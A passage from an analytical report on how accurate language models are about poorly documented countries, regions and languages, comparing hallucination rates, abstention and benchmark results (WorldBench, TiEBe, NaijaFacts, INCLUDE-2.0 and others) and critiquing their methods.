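Current models differ widely on this measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had rates of 4%. The next-lowest rate was 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, whose 1.7 billion parameters are too few to store much knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra answers more of the questions correctly than any other model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so a lack of knowledge does not explain its guessing.

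The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the ranking with 79% right and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67, so it must have been wrong on about 12% of the questions. That is roughly 57% of the 21% it did not answer correctly, so its hallucination rate is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's.

If such a model kept its 57% rate on questions about Monywa but got only 40% of them right, it would give false answers to 34% of those questions, compared with 12% on the test as a whole. If its rate were 4%, the same drop in correct answers would raise false answers only from about 1% to just over 2%.

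Equal hallucination rates also would not show that a model is equally trustworthy about two places. In the Toronto and Monywa example, when a mistake loses 3 points, the rate is 29% for Toronto (8 of 28) and 4% for Monywa (3 of 73), although one in ten of the model's answers is false for both cities.

Developers can reduce guessing without giving up right answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The rate was later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but guessing may not have increased, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the test in October. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a "hallucination rate" of 4.2%, which the company then changed to 2% (Fortune, 2026). Figures so far below 51% must come from a different measure, so a hallucination rate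 is hard to interpret without knowing how it was defined.

Artificial Analysis breaks its results down by subject and, for software questions, by programming language, but not by country. Its test therefore can't show whether models guess more about some places than others.

### Claims from the Global North and South

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 5,000 claims, in 47 languages, that professional fact-checkers had already rated true or false. Most of the prompts were plain questions in the language of the claim, such as "Is this true?" The researchers counted a reply as a verdict only if it called the claim true or false outright, so a reply containing "probably" counted as an abstention. They measured confidence by the share of claims that received a verdict, which they call the certainty rate, though they did not ask the models to state probabilities.

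They then compared 1,000 claims about the Global North, broadly the richer countries, with 1,000 about the Global South, balancing true and false claims in each set. Five of the larger models gave 22 to 28% fewer verdicts on the claims about the Global South, while the two smallest Llama 2 models gave about 12% fewer. Thin coverage therefore led to more abstention, especially in larger models.

The gap in knowledge about the South led to more errors as well as more abstentions. When the models gave a verdict, five of them, including o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, were 6 to 12% less accurate on Southern claims than on Northern ones. GPT-4o was 3.9% less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. When Qazi and colleagues counted abstentions as correct, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 did somewhat better on Southern claims than on Northern ones, while the two smallest Llama models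 did worse.

These models are all well out of date. The researchers did not use the same mix of languages in both sets, so some of the difference may come from language. The true-or-false format also raises the score of a model that guesses, because a blind guess is right about half the time.

The study also shows how each kind of failure affects a user. GPT-4 gave a verdict on 27% of Portuguese claims, and 81% of those verdicts were right. Llama 2 7B gave a verdict on 82% of the claims, and 63% of those verdicts were right. At those rates, a fact-checker with 1,000 claims would get 219 right verdicts and 51 wrong ones from GPT-4, and 517 right and 303 wrong from Llama. Llama's 550 extra verdicts would add 298 right ones and 252 wrong ones, little better than chance.

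Qazi and colleagues warn that caution has a downside for fact-checkers in the Global South, who often have few resources and need verdicts quickly. They are right, but fact-checkers who have to recheck all 820 of Llama's verdicts save little work, and if they skip the rechecking they will publish hundreds of errors. An abstention does more harm to a person who has nowhere else to look, but that person is also the least able to catch a false answer.

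The scoring formula can express this trade-off. In the invented Monywa example, guessing adds 21 right answers and 49 false ones, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from a false answer is less than 43% of the benefit from a right one (21 divided by 49). That may be true for a pub quiz, but it is unlikely for the opening hours of an emergency clinic. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on the application and its users. They therefore propose stating a threshold openly in tests, even a somewhat arbitrary one, so that a model can adjust to it.

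### Two audits by country

In *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) asked Llama 3 8B, a small open model, for eight figures about each of 213 countries and territories in 2025, such as private investment in AI and the number of AI patents granted. The model said it did not know in 44.0% of the 1,704 replies and gave a number in 11.4%. Nearly all the others discussed the subject without giving the figure. Ten of the 30 places with the most refusals were in sub-Saharan Africa and none was in Western Europe. Hung concluded that the model's knowledge is concentrated in richer countries.

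The audit can't support that conclusion, because Hung counted any number as "factual" without checking it. Meta released Llama 3 before 2025, so the model could not have learned that year's final figures. Any number it gave was a guess or at best a forecast, and declining to answer was the right response for every country.

Hung's list of the 20 best-known countries therefore shows where the model was most likely to guess. It includes Angola, Laos and Madagascar but not the United States, Britain or China. Angola is also among the 30 places with the most refusals. Each country had only eight questions, and vague replies count towards neither list, so a few refusals and a few numerical answers are enough to put a country on both.

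*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, June 2026), a follow-up study, corrected many of these problems. It tested four much larger open models on 18 indicators for years between 2010 and 2023, which fall within the models' training periods. Hung counted a number as accurate if it was within 10% of the value recorded in a database. Of 35,880 replies, 27.4% were accurate and 71.8% gave a wrong number. The models replied that they did not know less than 0.1% of the time, even though the basic question requested a number only "if the information is available to you".

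The follow-up therefore measures errors properly, but it can't show where models abstain, because these models almost never did. Hung suggests that large models in general rarely decline to answer. The 4% hallucination rates of Google's models are strong evidence against that, and make it more likely that the four developers didn't train their models to abstain on such questions.

In the follow-up, 35.1% of answers were accurate for Africa and 24.4% for Europe, the opposite of the expected regional pattern. Hung suggests that the 10% margin favours countries with small values, and compares an answer of 40 papers where the true number is 44 with an answer of 12,000 where it is 15,000. But the first answer is 9% out and the second is 20% out, so the example shows only that the less accurate answer fails.

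Hung's other explanation, that the database holds different indicators for different countries, is more convincing. The database records the computing power used to train AI models for only 22 countries, mostly rich ones, and the four models correctly answered only 1.8% of questions about training computing power and model size. It records the number of AI laws passed in 2023 for 124 countries. If most of those countries passed none, a model that always answers zero will score well on those questions. Africa's advantage remained after Hung adjusted statistically for broad themes, but each theme combines indicators that may differ greatly in difficulty.

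### Whether confidence is as accurate for obscure places

Abstention protects people who ask about Monywa only if the model's confidence about Monywa is accurate. Suppose the answers the model gave about the city with 90% confidence were right only 60% of the time. With a penalty of 3 points, the model in the earlier example would still give the same 30 answers, but 12 of them would be false instead of 3.

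A direct test would compare stated confidence with accuracy, separately for famous and obscure places. Artificial Analysis groups its results by subject, Qazi and colleagues counted verdicts without measuring probabilities, and Hung did not record confidence, so none of them ran this test. But the models that Qazi and colleagues studied abstained more on Southern claims, and in several of them the remaining verdicts were still less accurate, which suggests that those models did not abstain often enough.

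Terven and colleagues adjusted their trained selector's confidence on one set of English trivia questions, then used it unchanged on another. On the second set it scored worse than a system that always abstains, so too few of the answers it released were right for the confidence it had assigned them, although the automatic grading may have rejected some right answers. This suggests that a developer who sets a threshold using questions about well-covered places risks the same problem when users ask about thinly covered ones.

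Models may already contain some of the information they need to abstain. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly ten small models leaned towards answering before they produced their first word. For a randomly chosen pair of questions, one answerable and one not, a model leaned more towards answering the answerable one about 81% of the time. But it leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

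Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components. Early in the calculation, some of these components push the model towards answering. Later, others push it towards abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse the earlier push. A simple classifier based on these components made the right choice 12 percentage points more often than the models did. The unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or lacked the information needed to answer them. A question about Monywa's hospital has an answer, and the experiment did not test whether similar signals appear when a model hasn't learned it.

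## What tests across countries and localities have found

Researchers measure reliability gaps by asking models comparable questions about many places and comparing the scores. They have done this with national statistics, news events, disputed claims and street maps. Most results show lower accuracy for poorer and less documented places. A few show little or no difference, and some of those result from how the researchers chose or scored the questions.

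### The same statistics for every country

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested 20 models released in 2023 on 2,225 questions about eleven statistics that the World Bank publishes for nearly every country, such as population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions per person. Fifteen of the models were open and had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the others included GPT-4 and an early Gemini. All 20 are now obsolete, so the results serve mainly as a baseline for later work.

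The researchers calculated the error in each answer by dividing its difference from the true value by the larger of the two numbers, which gives a result between 0 and 1. If a country has 50 million people and the model answers 40 million, the error is 10/50, or 0.2. The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa, about 1.5 times as high. The average error rose steadily as income fell, from 0.346 for high-income countries to 0.480 for low-income ones. The 15 countries with the smallest errors were all high-income, 13 of them European, and the 15 with the largest errors were all low-income.

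Every model had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions. Moayeri and colleagues also sorted the countries into random groups to see how large a gap could arise by chance. For nearly every model, the real regions differed far more than the random groups did.

Part of the gap may come from the statistics themselves and how error is measured. The measure counts the same absolute error more heavily when the true value is small. A model that gives emissions of 0.2 tonnes per person where the truth is 0.1 has an error of 0.5, while one that gives 8.1 where the truth is 8.0 has an error of about 0.01. Very low emissions are typical of poor countries, and emissions were among the statistics with the widest gaps. For access to electricity, a model can answer 100% for a rich country without having learned anything about that country, because almost everyone in rich countries has it.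 Still, the gap appeared on most of the eleven statistics, and these two objections don't apply to all of them.

*WorldBench* also excludes the roughly 11% of replies that contained no usable number, so its figures don't show whether models declined more often when asked about poor countries. Citations did not help in spotting errors. The 650 replies that mentioned the World Bank had an average error of 0.465, about as high as for sub-Saharan Africa as a whole. Repeating the questions helped slightly. When Moayeri and colleagues asked each one five times, the answers tended to vary more for countries with larger errors. The correlation was strong for population (0.75) but only 0.3 to 0.4 for most other statistics.

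### Events, national income and population

Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025), in *TiEBe*, tested models on news events. They collected the articles cited in Wikipedia's year-by-year lists of countries' notable events, covering 2015 to April 2025. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, used these articles to write 17,370 questions in English about 22 countries and the world as a whole. In April 2025 the researchers put the questions to nine models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large. DeepSeek-V3 also marked the answers, and agreed with a human marker on 88.5% of a sample of 200.

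Twelve of the 22 countries scored at least 20 points below the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo was among the worst. (These are the results in English. Translating the questions into Amharic or Tok Pisin lowered accuracy further.)

Some of this gap could come from the dates of the events in the questions. Almost four in five questions about the DR Congo concern events from 2023 onwards, compared with about three in ten about the United States, and the training of some models ended in 2023. Almeida and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only earlier events. Nine countries were still at least 20 points behind, and the largest gap was 40 points. But this comparison includes only 31 English questions about the DR Congo and 34 about Papua New Guinea, so the scores for the worst-covered countries are rough.

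The choice of events probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. The Wikipedia pages list 4,466 events for the United Kingdom, or about 69 per million inhabitants, and 185 for the DR Congo, or about two per million. A Congolese event presumably has to be much bigger news to be listed, which should make it easier for a model to recall. Most African countries have so few listed events that they would be hard to include in such a test. The scoring counts refusals as wrong answers, so the 41-point gap reflects both false statements and refusals.

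Almeida and colleagues then compared accuracy on the earlier events with each country's gross domestic product (GDP) and population. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the countries in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.73 with GDP but only 0.15 with population.

A country's GDP is its population multiplied by its output per person, so a large GDP can come from either. In 2015, the year of the researchers' figures, Ethiopia had more than four times as many people as Australia, but Australia's economy was about 21 times as large as Ethiopia's. Accuracy correlates only weakly with population, so its high correlation with GDP must come mostly from output per person.

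The paper's country figures allow a more exact version of this argument. Across the 22 countries, GDP and population have a rank correlation of 0.51. The standard formula for the correlation between accuracy and GDP with population held constant then gives:

(0.73 − 0.15 × 0.51) / √((1 − 0.15²) × (1 − 0.51²)) ≈ 0.77

The top line subtracts what population could account for, and the bottom line rescales the result. This adjustment raises the correlation slightly. Among countries with similar populations, the models were more accurate about those with larger economies, and therefore more output per person.

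Populous countries appear more often in training text, but they also have more towns, politicians and accidents for that text to cover. India can have far more text than New Zealand and still have less about each event.

Moayeri and colleagues found much weaker links to national income. In their data, a country's error correlated at −0.19 with GDP, −0.14 with population and −0.40 with output per worker, which was the strongest link. These figures are hard to compare with those of Almeida and colleagues, partly because Moayeri and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each model and each statistic and then averaged them, so noise in each one can pull the average towards zero. They also used GDP itself, which gives a few very large economies a lot of influence, whereas Almeida and colleagues used ranks. In both studies, population mattered little.

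### True and false claims

In *Global-Liar*, Mirza, Coelho and colleagues (2024) compared successive versions of the same models on 600 statements, 100 from each of six regions. Half of the statements were true and half were false. The false ones came from the news agency AFP's fact-checking service and the true ones from well-known newspapers. The regional results use the 300 statements from before September 2021, when the models' training data ended. The models could answer "true", "false" or "unclear", and the researchers counted "unclear" as wrong.

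| Model version (2023) | North America | Africa | Global North | Global South | North–South gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March | 84% | 62% | 75.3% | 58.6% | 16.7 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 76% | 60% | 72.0% | 61.3% | 10.7 |
| GPT-4, March | 96% | 64% | 88.0% | 75.3% | 12.7 |
| GPT-4, June | 88% | 48% | 82.6% | 66.6% | 16.0 |

Mirza and colleagues put the Asia-Pacific region in the Global North, although it includes many poorer countries, so a stricter division might show a wider gap.

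Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in March improved both groups' scores, but the share of statements the model failed to judge correctly fell by about half for the North and by only two fifths for the South. The South's failure rate was 1.7 times the North's with GPT-3.5 and twice the North's with GPT-4. Thinking had the same effect on rare facts in the tests by Calderon and colleagues.

GPT-4's score on African statements fell from 64% in the March version to 48% in the June version, three months later. Greater caution may explain much of the drop. Across all regions, the June version labelled 42 true statements "unclear", compared with nine for the March version, and it accepted fewer false statements as true. An update that makes a model more cautious can therefore cause the largest loss of correct answers where the model was already least certain.

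These samples are too small to show much detail. Each region has about 50 statements, so a single regional score could be off by about 14 points in either direction, and the eight statements that GPT-4 lost on Africa are weak evidence for any conclusion. The North–South gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is small enough to establish that these models did worse on the South, but the apparent change between versions could be chance. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions with Agent and Retrieval* (2025) reports a gap in the same direction for every model it covers.

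### Cities, counties and regions

If thin coverage causes errors, it should also cause them within rich countries, where little is written about most villages. Tests comparing places within a country are newer, and two of the three largest can't show whether thin coverage causes errors there.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built multiple-choice questions from two map databases, OpenStreetMap and Foursquare. One question asks which option is a real place in Beijing: an invented café, an actual library or neither. There are 2,100 questions per city, about its places, its roads and how they connect. They first tested models on Beijing, London and New York, then added Cairo, Kabul and Sucre (in Bolivia) as cities with less information online. They concluded that models hallucinate more about such cities.

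Their own results don't support this, except in comparison with New York. The next table averages the scores of the seven models they tested on all six cities. These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3.

| City | Average score | Random guessing | Points above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 46.2% | 34.4% | 11.8 |
| Sucre | 42.3% | 34.7% | 7.6 |
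| Kabul | 40.5% | 33.6% | 6.9 |
| Beijing | 42.1% | 35.5% | 6.5 |
| Cairo | 40.3% | 36.9% | 3.4 |
| London | 39.6% | 36.9% | 2.7 |

London comes last, and Kabul and Sucre each score higher on six of the seven models. This is probably because a random entry from a map of London is one of a huge number of cafés and side streets, while the map of Sucre has fewer entries and a larger share of them are prominent. That seems likelier than the models having learned more about Kabul than about London. The models did little better than guessing almost everywhere, which suggests that most of the questions in every city were about obscure places.

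In *LocalBench*, Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker (2026) tested AI models' local knowledge within the United States. They chose 60 urban, 60 suburban and 60 rural counties and turned 34 official statistics for each into questions. They added questions from local newspapers and local Reddit forums, for a total of 14,782 questions about 526 counties. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

On questions without a numerical answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best from memory, with 52.5% right. GPT-4.1 scored 47.0% and the older GPT-4o 32.8%. On numerical questions, where an answer had to be within 2% of the true figure, no model got more than 12.8% right from memory. Models of that generation therefore got most local statistics wrong even for the country with the most text about it.

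Two models from the same company also failed differently on the numerical questions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both scored 6.2%, but GPT-4o answered only 39.8% of the questions, while GPT-4.1 answered all of them. If the scores count every question asked, GPT-4o gave a wrong figure for about a third of the questions and GPT-4.1 for 94%.

*LocalBench* also found that the Qwen3 models with 14, 32 and 235 billion parameters were about equally accurate on questions without a numerical answer (27 to 28%). Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that size doesn't help with local knowledge, which goes against most of the evidence on rare facts. But accuracy may have stayed flat because the largest model uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token, and because some of the questions ask how two counties compare, which a model can often guess. The paper also reports that web search raised Gemini's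 accuracy by 13.6 points, but that figure matches the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. Adding search to Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its accuracy by 4.3 points.

*LocalBench* doesn't show whether models are worse on rural counties than on urban ones, because Gao and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the three kinds of county. About 55% of their newspaper and forum questions are about urban counties and 20% about rural ones, because researchers can only draw these questions from what people have already written about a county.

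The best evidence from inside a rich country comes from France. *CARTE* (2026) tested 32 open models and three commercial ones on the culture and geography of the French regions. The best open model below 30 billion parameters answered 75% of questions correctly, and accuracy differed by twelve points between the best-known region and the least-known. That gap is larger than the one between two typical regions, and the number of usable sources varied by region. It is still sizeable for one country and one language, and national wealth can't explain it.

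### Whether newer models have closed the gap

*NaijaFacts* (November 2026) is the clearest sign that the old gaps between countries persist in late 2026 models, even though these models know far more than those of 2023. It uses the same 100 questions for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. It covers eight models, including leading ones from American, European and Chinese developers. In English, average accuracy was about 30 points lower for Nigeria than for the other two countries. Because the questions match, the gap can't be due to harder questions about Nigeria. A shortage of text in other languages can't easily explain it either, since Nigeria has a large press in English.

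The 30-point average gap includes two small versions of Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters each, that other developers had adapted to Nigerian languages. It could therefore overstate the gap for the strongest models.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (November 2026) suggests that the remaining gaps are concentrated in particular countries. Models missed 13.6% of its regional questions in both the original language and English, and in a few countries they missed more than 30% in both. When a model misses a question in both languages, it probably never stored the fact or can't recall it, so better translation wouldn't help.

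A third test of recent models found almost no gap between rich and poor countries when models answered from memory, but the test was too hard for a large gap to show. *MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine models from 2025 and 2026 could work out distances, directions and boundaries in 201 countries and territories. Eight of the nine did better on high-income countries than on low-income ones, by at most 5.8 points after adjustment for the mix of question types. But the models got only 12 to 23% of the questions right overall, while always giving the most common answer to each type of question would have scored 28.8%.

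Böckling and colleagues gave one frontier model, Claude Fable 5.1, 109 of the questions along with all the facts needed to answer them. It got 73.4% right, well ahead of the other models, but they don't break that score down by country income. Hung's follow-up audit is another exception. It found higher scores for Africa than for Europe, probably because of its mix of indicators.

None of these newer tests reuses questions from *WorldBench* or *TiEBe*. The gaps of 1.5 times in numerical error, 41 points on news events, and 30 points on matched questions are on different scales, so they do not show a trend over time. Comparisons within a single test are safer, but few exist.

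In *TiEBe*, GPT-4.1 was 14 points more accurate than the older GPT-4o over all events but only two points more accurate on events before 2023, so most of its advantage came from knowing newer events. The small gain on older events leaves little room for a large improvement on the countries that were behind, unless accuracy fell elsewhere. *WorldBench* also found a regional gap in its most accurate model. That model's average error was 0.19, about half that of a typical model in the study, but its errors in the worst and best regions still differed by at least 0.1.

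The gap has closed on some very easy questions. The best model of 2023 had an average error of 3.6% on national populations, which leaves little room for a difference between continents. The largest gaps in *WorldBench* were in statistics that people quote less often, such as unemployment and the share of renewable energy. As models improve, researchers have to ask about rarer facts to find a gap. However, the results for Nigeria suggest that the gap also persists on questions that models can answer about Britain.

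### Wealth or coverage

A correlation between models' accuracy and GDP does not show that scarce text causes their errors. Richer countries also have more text written about them, so comparing accuracy with GDP can't separate the effect of wealth from the effect of coverage. Across the 22 countries in *TiEBe*, GDP has a rank correlation of 0.61 with the number of events that Wikipedia lists.

*WorldBench* gives an apparent reason to doubt that coverage is the cause. The World Bank publishes the same table for Chad as for Norway, and Moayeri and colleagues think that many models had these tables in their training data. If so, those models could have learned every country's figures. They still suspect that the amount of training data plays a large part, but they leave the cause open. Repetition could explain why the amount would matter even if every country's figures were included. Models recall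 repeated facts much better, and newspapers and government sites repeat Norway's unemployment rate many times, while Chad's may appear in little besides the World Bank's own table.

Disagreements between published statistics could also lower the scores for poor countries. Moayeri and colleagues note that international organisations publish slightly different values for the same statistic. If those differences are larger where national statistical offices are weak, a model could correctly repeat one organisation's figure and still lose points because the test uses another's.

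*MultiGlobeQA* offers firmer evidence that missing knowledge can't fully explain the gap between countries. Even when Böckling and colleagues put all the necessary facts in the prompt, all nine models did better on high-income than on low-income countries, by 2.3 to 9.0 points. For every open model, this gap was wider than when the model answered from memory. The supplied facts were typically 1.4 times as long for high-income countries, so the underlying map data may have been richer there. If so, uneven documentation would still be the cause, but through the test material rather than training. Accuracy also didn't rise steadily with income, and eight of the nine models scored highest on a middle-income group.

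Places where wealth and coverage diverge would better test which one matters more. Germany's economy is about 19 times the size of New Zealand's, but Wikipedia's yearly pages list 374 events for Germany and 961 for New Zealand. If accuracy depends on coverage rather than income, models should do worse on Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which Wikipedia covers thinly, than on other countries of similar income. South America may be an opposite case, since *ListQA* (2026) reports that models score among their best there and lowest on Africa and Asia. That would fit coverage better than income, but only if the questions about South America are as hard as the rest.

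The strongest evidence so far that thin coverage causes errors is the experiment in which Kandpal and colleagues deleted training documents, but it did not compare places. The correlation that Smith and colleagues found between topic frequency and recall also supports this link. The effect holds for facts in general, so it probably holds for facts about countries too. No one has yet measured how much of the gap between Nigeria and Britain it explains. To do so, researchers would have to count the training documents that contain the answer to each question and then compare rich and poor countries at equal counts. That is possible for models with open training data, and *NanoKnow* already did the counting for general questions. If models were still less accurate on poor countries at equal counts, adding text about those countries would not be enough to close the gap.

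## Separating the effect of place from the effect of language

Most of the country comparisons so far used questions in English. Many people in thinly documented countries ask in another language, so a wrong answer can have two causes. If a Nigerian asks a chatbot in Yoruba for Nigeria's fertility rate and gets a false figure, the model may have misunderstood the Yoruba, it may never have learned the figure in any language, or both. More training text in Yoruba might fix the first problem, but fixing the second requires text about Nigeria, which could be in English.

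Researchers can separate the effects of place and language by asking a model about Nigeria in English, which avoids its weak Yoruba, and about Britain in Yoruba, which avoids its thin coverage of Nigeria.

### Three countries in five languages

*NaijaFacts* varies both place and language. Its 100 questions are mostly about population and health statistics. Native speakers at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote them in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin (a creole based on English), then translated them into English. Each of the eight models answered every question in all five languages for Nigeria, the UK and the US, giving 1,500 answers per model. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

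| Country asked about | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 17.5% | 15.1% | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| UK | 49.2% | 44.9% | 35.2% | 34.2% | 27.5% |
| US | 50.2% | 44.2% | 35.1% | 33.5% | 26.6% |

The languages rank in the same order by accuracy for all three countries. One question asked for the age range of the women interviewed in a Nigerian health survey (15 to 49). All eight models got it right in English, seven in Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yoruba. The researchers link the order to how much of each language is on the web. Pidgin has only about 1,600 Wikipedia articles, but accuracy drops less in Pidgin than in the other languages, which the researchers attribute to its closeness to English.

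Asking about Nigeria instead of the UK reduces the models' correct answers by 59%, whether the question is in English or Yoruba. Asking in Yoruba instead of English reduces them by 44% for either country. Place therefore has the larger effect, but not three times as large. The conclusion that place matters far more than language comes from comparing the 30-point gap between the countries in English with the 9-point drop on Nigeria when the language changes to Yoruba. The same change lowers accuracy on the UK by 22 points, because the models answer more questions about the UK correctly in English. When someone asks about Nigeria in Yoruba, both reductions apply in full.

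Results also differed between models, which the averages don't show. In the best models, the language effect has shrunk a great deal but the place effect has not. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 answered questions about the UK and the US almost as well in the Nigerian languages as in English, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost about two thirds of their correct answers. Yet the three strongest models, which scored 66 to 79% on the UK and the US in English, scored only 28 or 29% on Nigeria.

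The researchers also repeated the Nigerian questions in the four local languages but asked for the answers in English. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points in Yoruba and changed by less than a point in the other three languages. The same models scored 9 points higher when the question itself was in English, so the researchers go too far in concluding that the models lack the facts. The result does show that wording the answer in Yoruba is a minor problem. Most of the language effect must arise earlier, when the model processes the question or retrieves the fact.

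The next table gives the scores on Nigeria for the two small Llama 3 models adapted to African languages.

| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-ATLaS | 15% | 11% | 12% | 6% | 8% |
| AfroLlama-V1 | 11% | 7% | 6% | 0% | 5% |
| Mistral Large 3, for comparison | 17% | 14% | 7% | 2% | 2% |

Neither adapted model knew much about Nigeria. The developers of N-ATLaS trained it on about 200,000 examples in each of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Their own reviewers rated its Igbo above its Yoruba, but it got the fewest facts right in Igbo, so fluency in a language evidently does not ensure factual knowledge. The paper's further claim that adaptation did not make the models more consistent across languages is less certain. N-ATLaS beat Mistral Large 3, a model more than 80 times its size, in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. The researchers did not test the original Llama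 3, so the results do not show how much the adaptation helped.

The size of the place effect is also uncertain. For 81 of the 100 questions, the Nigerian answer comes from a single 2024 survey whose final report appeared in 2025, too late for some of the models, such as AfroLlama-V1 from 2024, to have learned it. The researchers argue that recency can't explain the effect because the models did no better on the 2006 census, but only three questions concern that census.

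Accuracy also depends on the subject. In a separate English-only test on all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 got 26% of statistical questions right, 96% of cultural ones and 98% of political ones. This probably explains why Afri-MCQA, a test discussed in *NaijaFacts* that covers everyday culture in 15 African languages, found language to be the bigger problem, since a model that has already learned the facts will make mistakes mainly because of language.

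### Subtracting the general difficulty of a language

*INCLUDE-2.0* addresses the same problem on a much larger scale, with over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, most of them from exams. GPT-5.5 translated all the questions into English and sorted them by the knowledge they need. Some need region-neutral knowledge, such as mathematics, while others need region-specific knowledge, such as local laws, national history or folk customs.

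The method assumes that answering a mathematics question requires as much Yoruba as answering a question about Nigerian history. If so, the accuracy a model loses on mathematics when the questions switch from English to Yoruba measures its general difficulty with Yoruba. Any extra loss on the regional questions suggests that the model has knowledge it can produce in English but not in Yoruba. The researchers measure loss as the share of the questions answered correctly in English that the model gets wrong in the original language.

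Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is asked 250 neutral questions and 250 regional ones. It gets 200 of the neutral questions right in English but misses 30 of those (15%) in Yoruba. It gets 100 of the regional questions right in English but misses 22 of those (22%) in Yoruba. At the 15% loss rate for neutral questions, weak Yoruba accounts for 15 of the 22 lost regional answers. The other seven are facts the model can recall only in English.

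This calculation excludes the 150 regional questions that the model got wrong in English, so the remainder does not measure how often a model is wrong about a place. A model that got every question about Nigeria wrong in every language could have a remainder of zero.

The measured remainders are small because most of the loss outside English also occurs on neutral questions. Across 24 models, the loss on regional questions ranged from 9.3% to 57.5%, but the largest remainder was 5.8 points, for Qwen3-32B.

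Even 5.8 points could be a by-product of guessing. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses in English is right a quarter of the time, and will usually be wrong if it guesses again in the other language. Qwen3-32B got about 57% of the regional questions right in English. If it guessed blindly whenever it did not know the answer, about 14 of those 57 points came from luck, and guessing again would lose 11 of them, or 19% of its correct answers. On neutral questions, where it scored 72%, the loss would be 10%. Guessing alone would therefore produce a 9-point difference between regional and neutral questions, even in a model that read both languages perfectly.

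The results look different when measured by plain accuracy. The next table, based on the paper's scores, shows accuracy in the original language minus accuracy in English, in points.

| Model | Regional questions | Neutral questions | Regional minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +9.7 | +5.6 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | +7.2 | +2.7 | +4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +4.9 | +1.0 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +4.3 | −1.1 | +5.4 |
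| Gemma 4-31B (open) | +3.8 | −1.2 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B (open) | −3.0 | −7.3 | +4.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B (open) | −11.0 | −16.3 | +5.3 |

The four commercial frontier models at the top of the table all did better on regional questions in the original language than in English. Eighteen of the 20 open-weight models did better in English. The two exceptions are both recent Gemma models from Google, so the difference may depend more on how well a model handles many languages than on whether its weights are public.

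The last column is positive for every model listed, meaning that the local language either helps more on regional questions than on neutral ones or hurts less. Models may recall facts about a place more easily in the language people use to write about it. But translation may also have damaged the regional questions, which are full of local names and terms, and nobody checked all of GPT-5.5's English versions. Gemini did 5.6 points better in the original language even on neutral questions, where English should be no handicap, which may be a sign of such damage. Another explanation for weak models is that their scores on regional questions are already close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the local language can't lower them much.

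Translation also complicates the finding that models miss about a third of the regional questions from Ghana and Nigeria in both languages. The paper counts a question as missed in both if the models as a group scored no better than chance on either version. Ghana's questions came in six languages and Nigeria's in 13, some as small as Jju. If GPT-5.5 misread a Jju question when translating it, the English version is unanswerable too, and the models wrongly appear not to know the fact. The researchers warn against comparing countries, because the exams differ. *NaijaFacts*, which used matched questions and human translators, is better evidence that models know little about Nigeria.

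### Tests translated out of English

In *TiEBe*, their test of models' knowledge of news events, Almeida and colleagues asked questions about 16 non-English-speaking countries in both English and a main local language. For ten of the 16, average accuracy differed by less than 3 points between the two versions. But in every model, accuracy was much lower in Amharic for Ethiopia and in Tok Pisin for Papua New Guinea. Both versions covered the same events, so these drops come from language and add to the errors the models already made in English.

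Some of the drop in accuracy outside English may come from the test, because DeepSeek-V3 translated the questions and marked the answers, and its Amharic and Tok Pisin may be poor. Lower accuracy also does not always mean more false statements. Qwen2-72B's accuracy fell the most outside English, largely because it more often refused to answer.

The countries whose languages fared worst are also among the poorest in the test. Across all 22 countries, the rank correlation between accuracy and the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, was 0.55 in English and 0.75 in the local languages. An English-only comparison therefore understates the inaccuracy that people in such countries experience.

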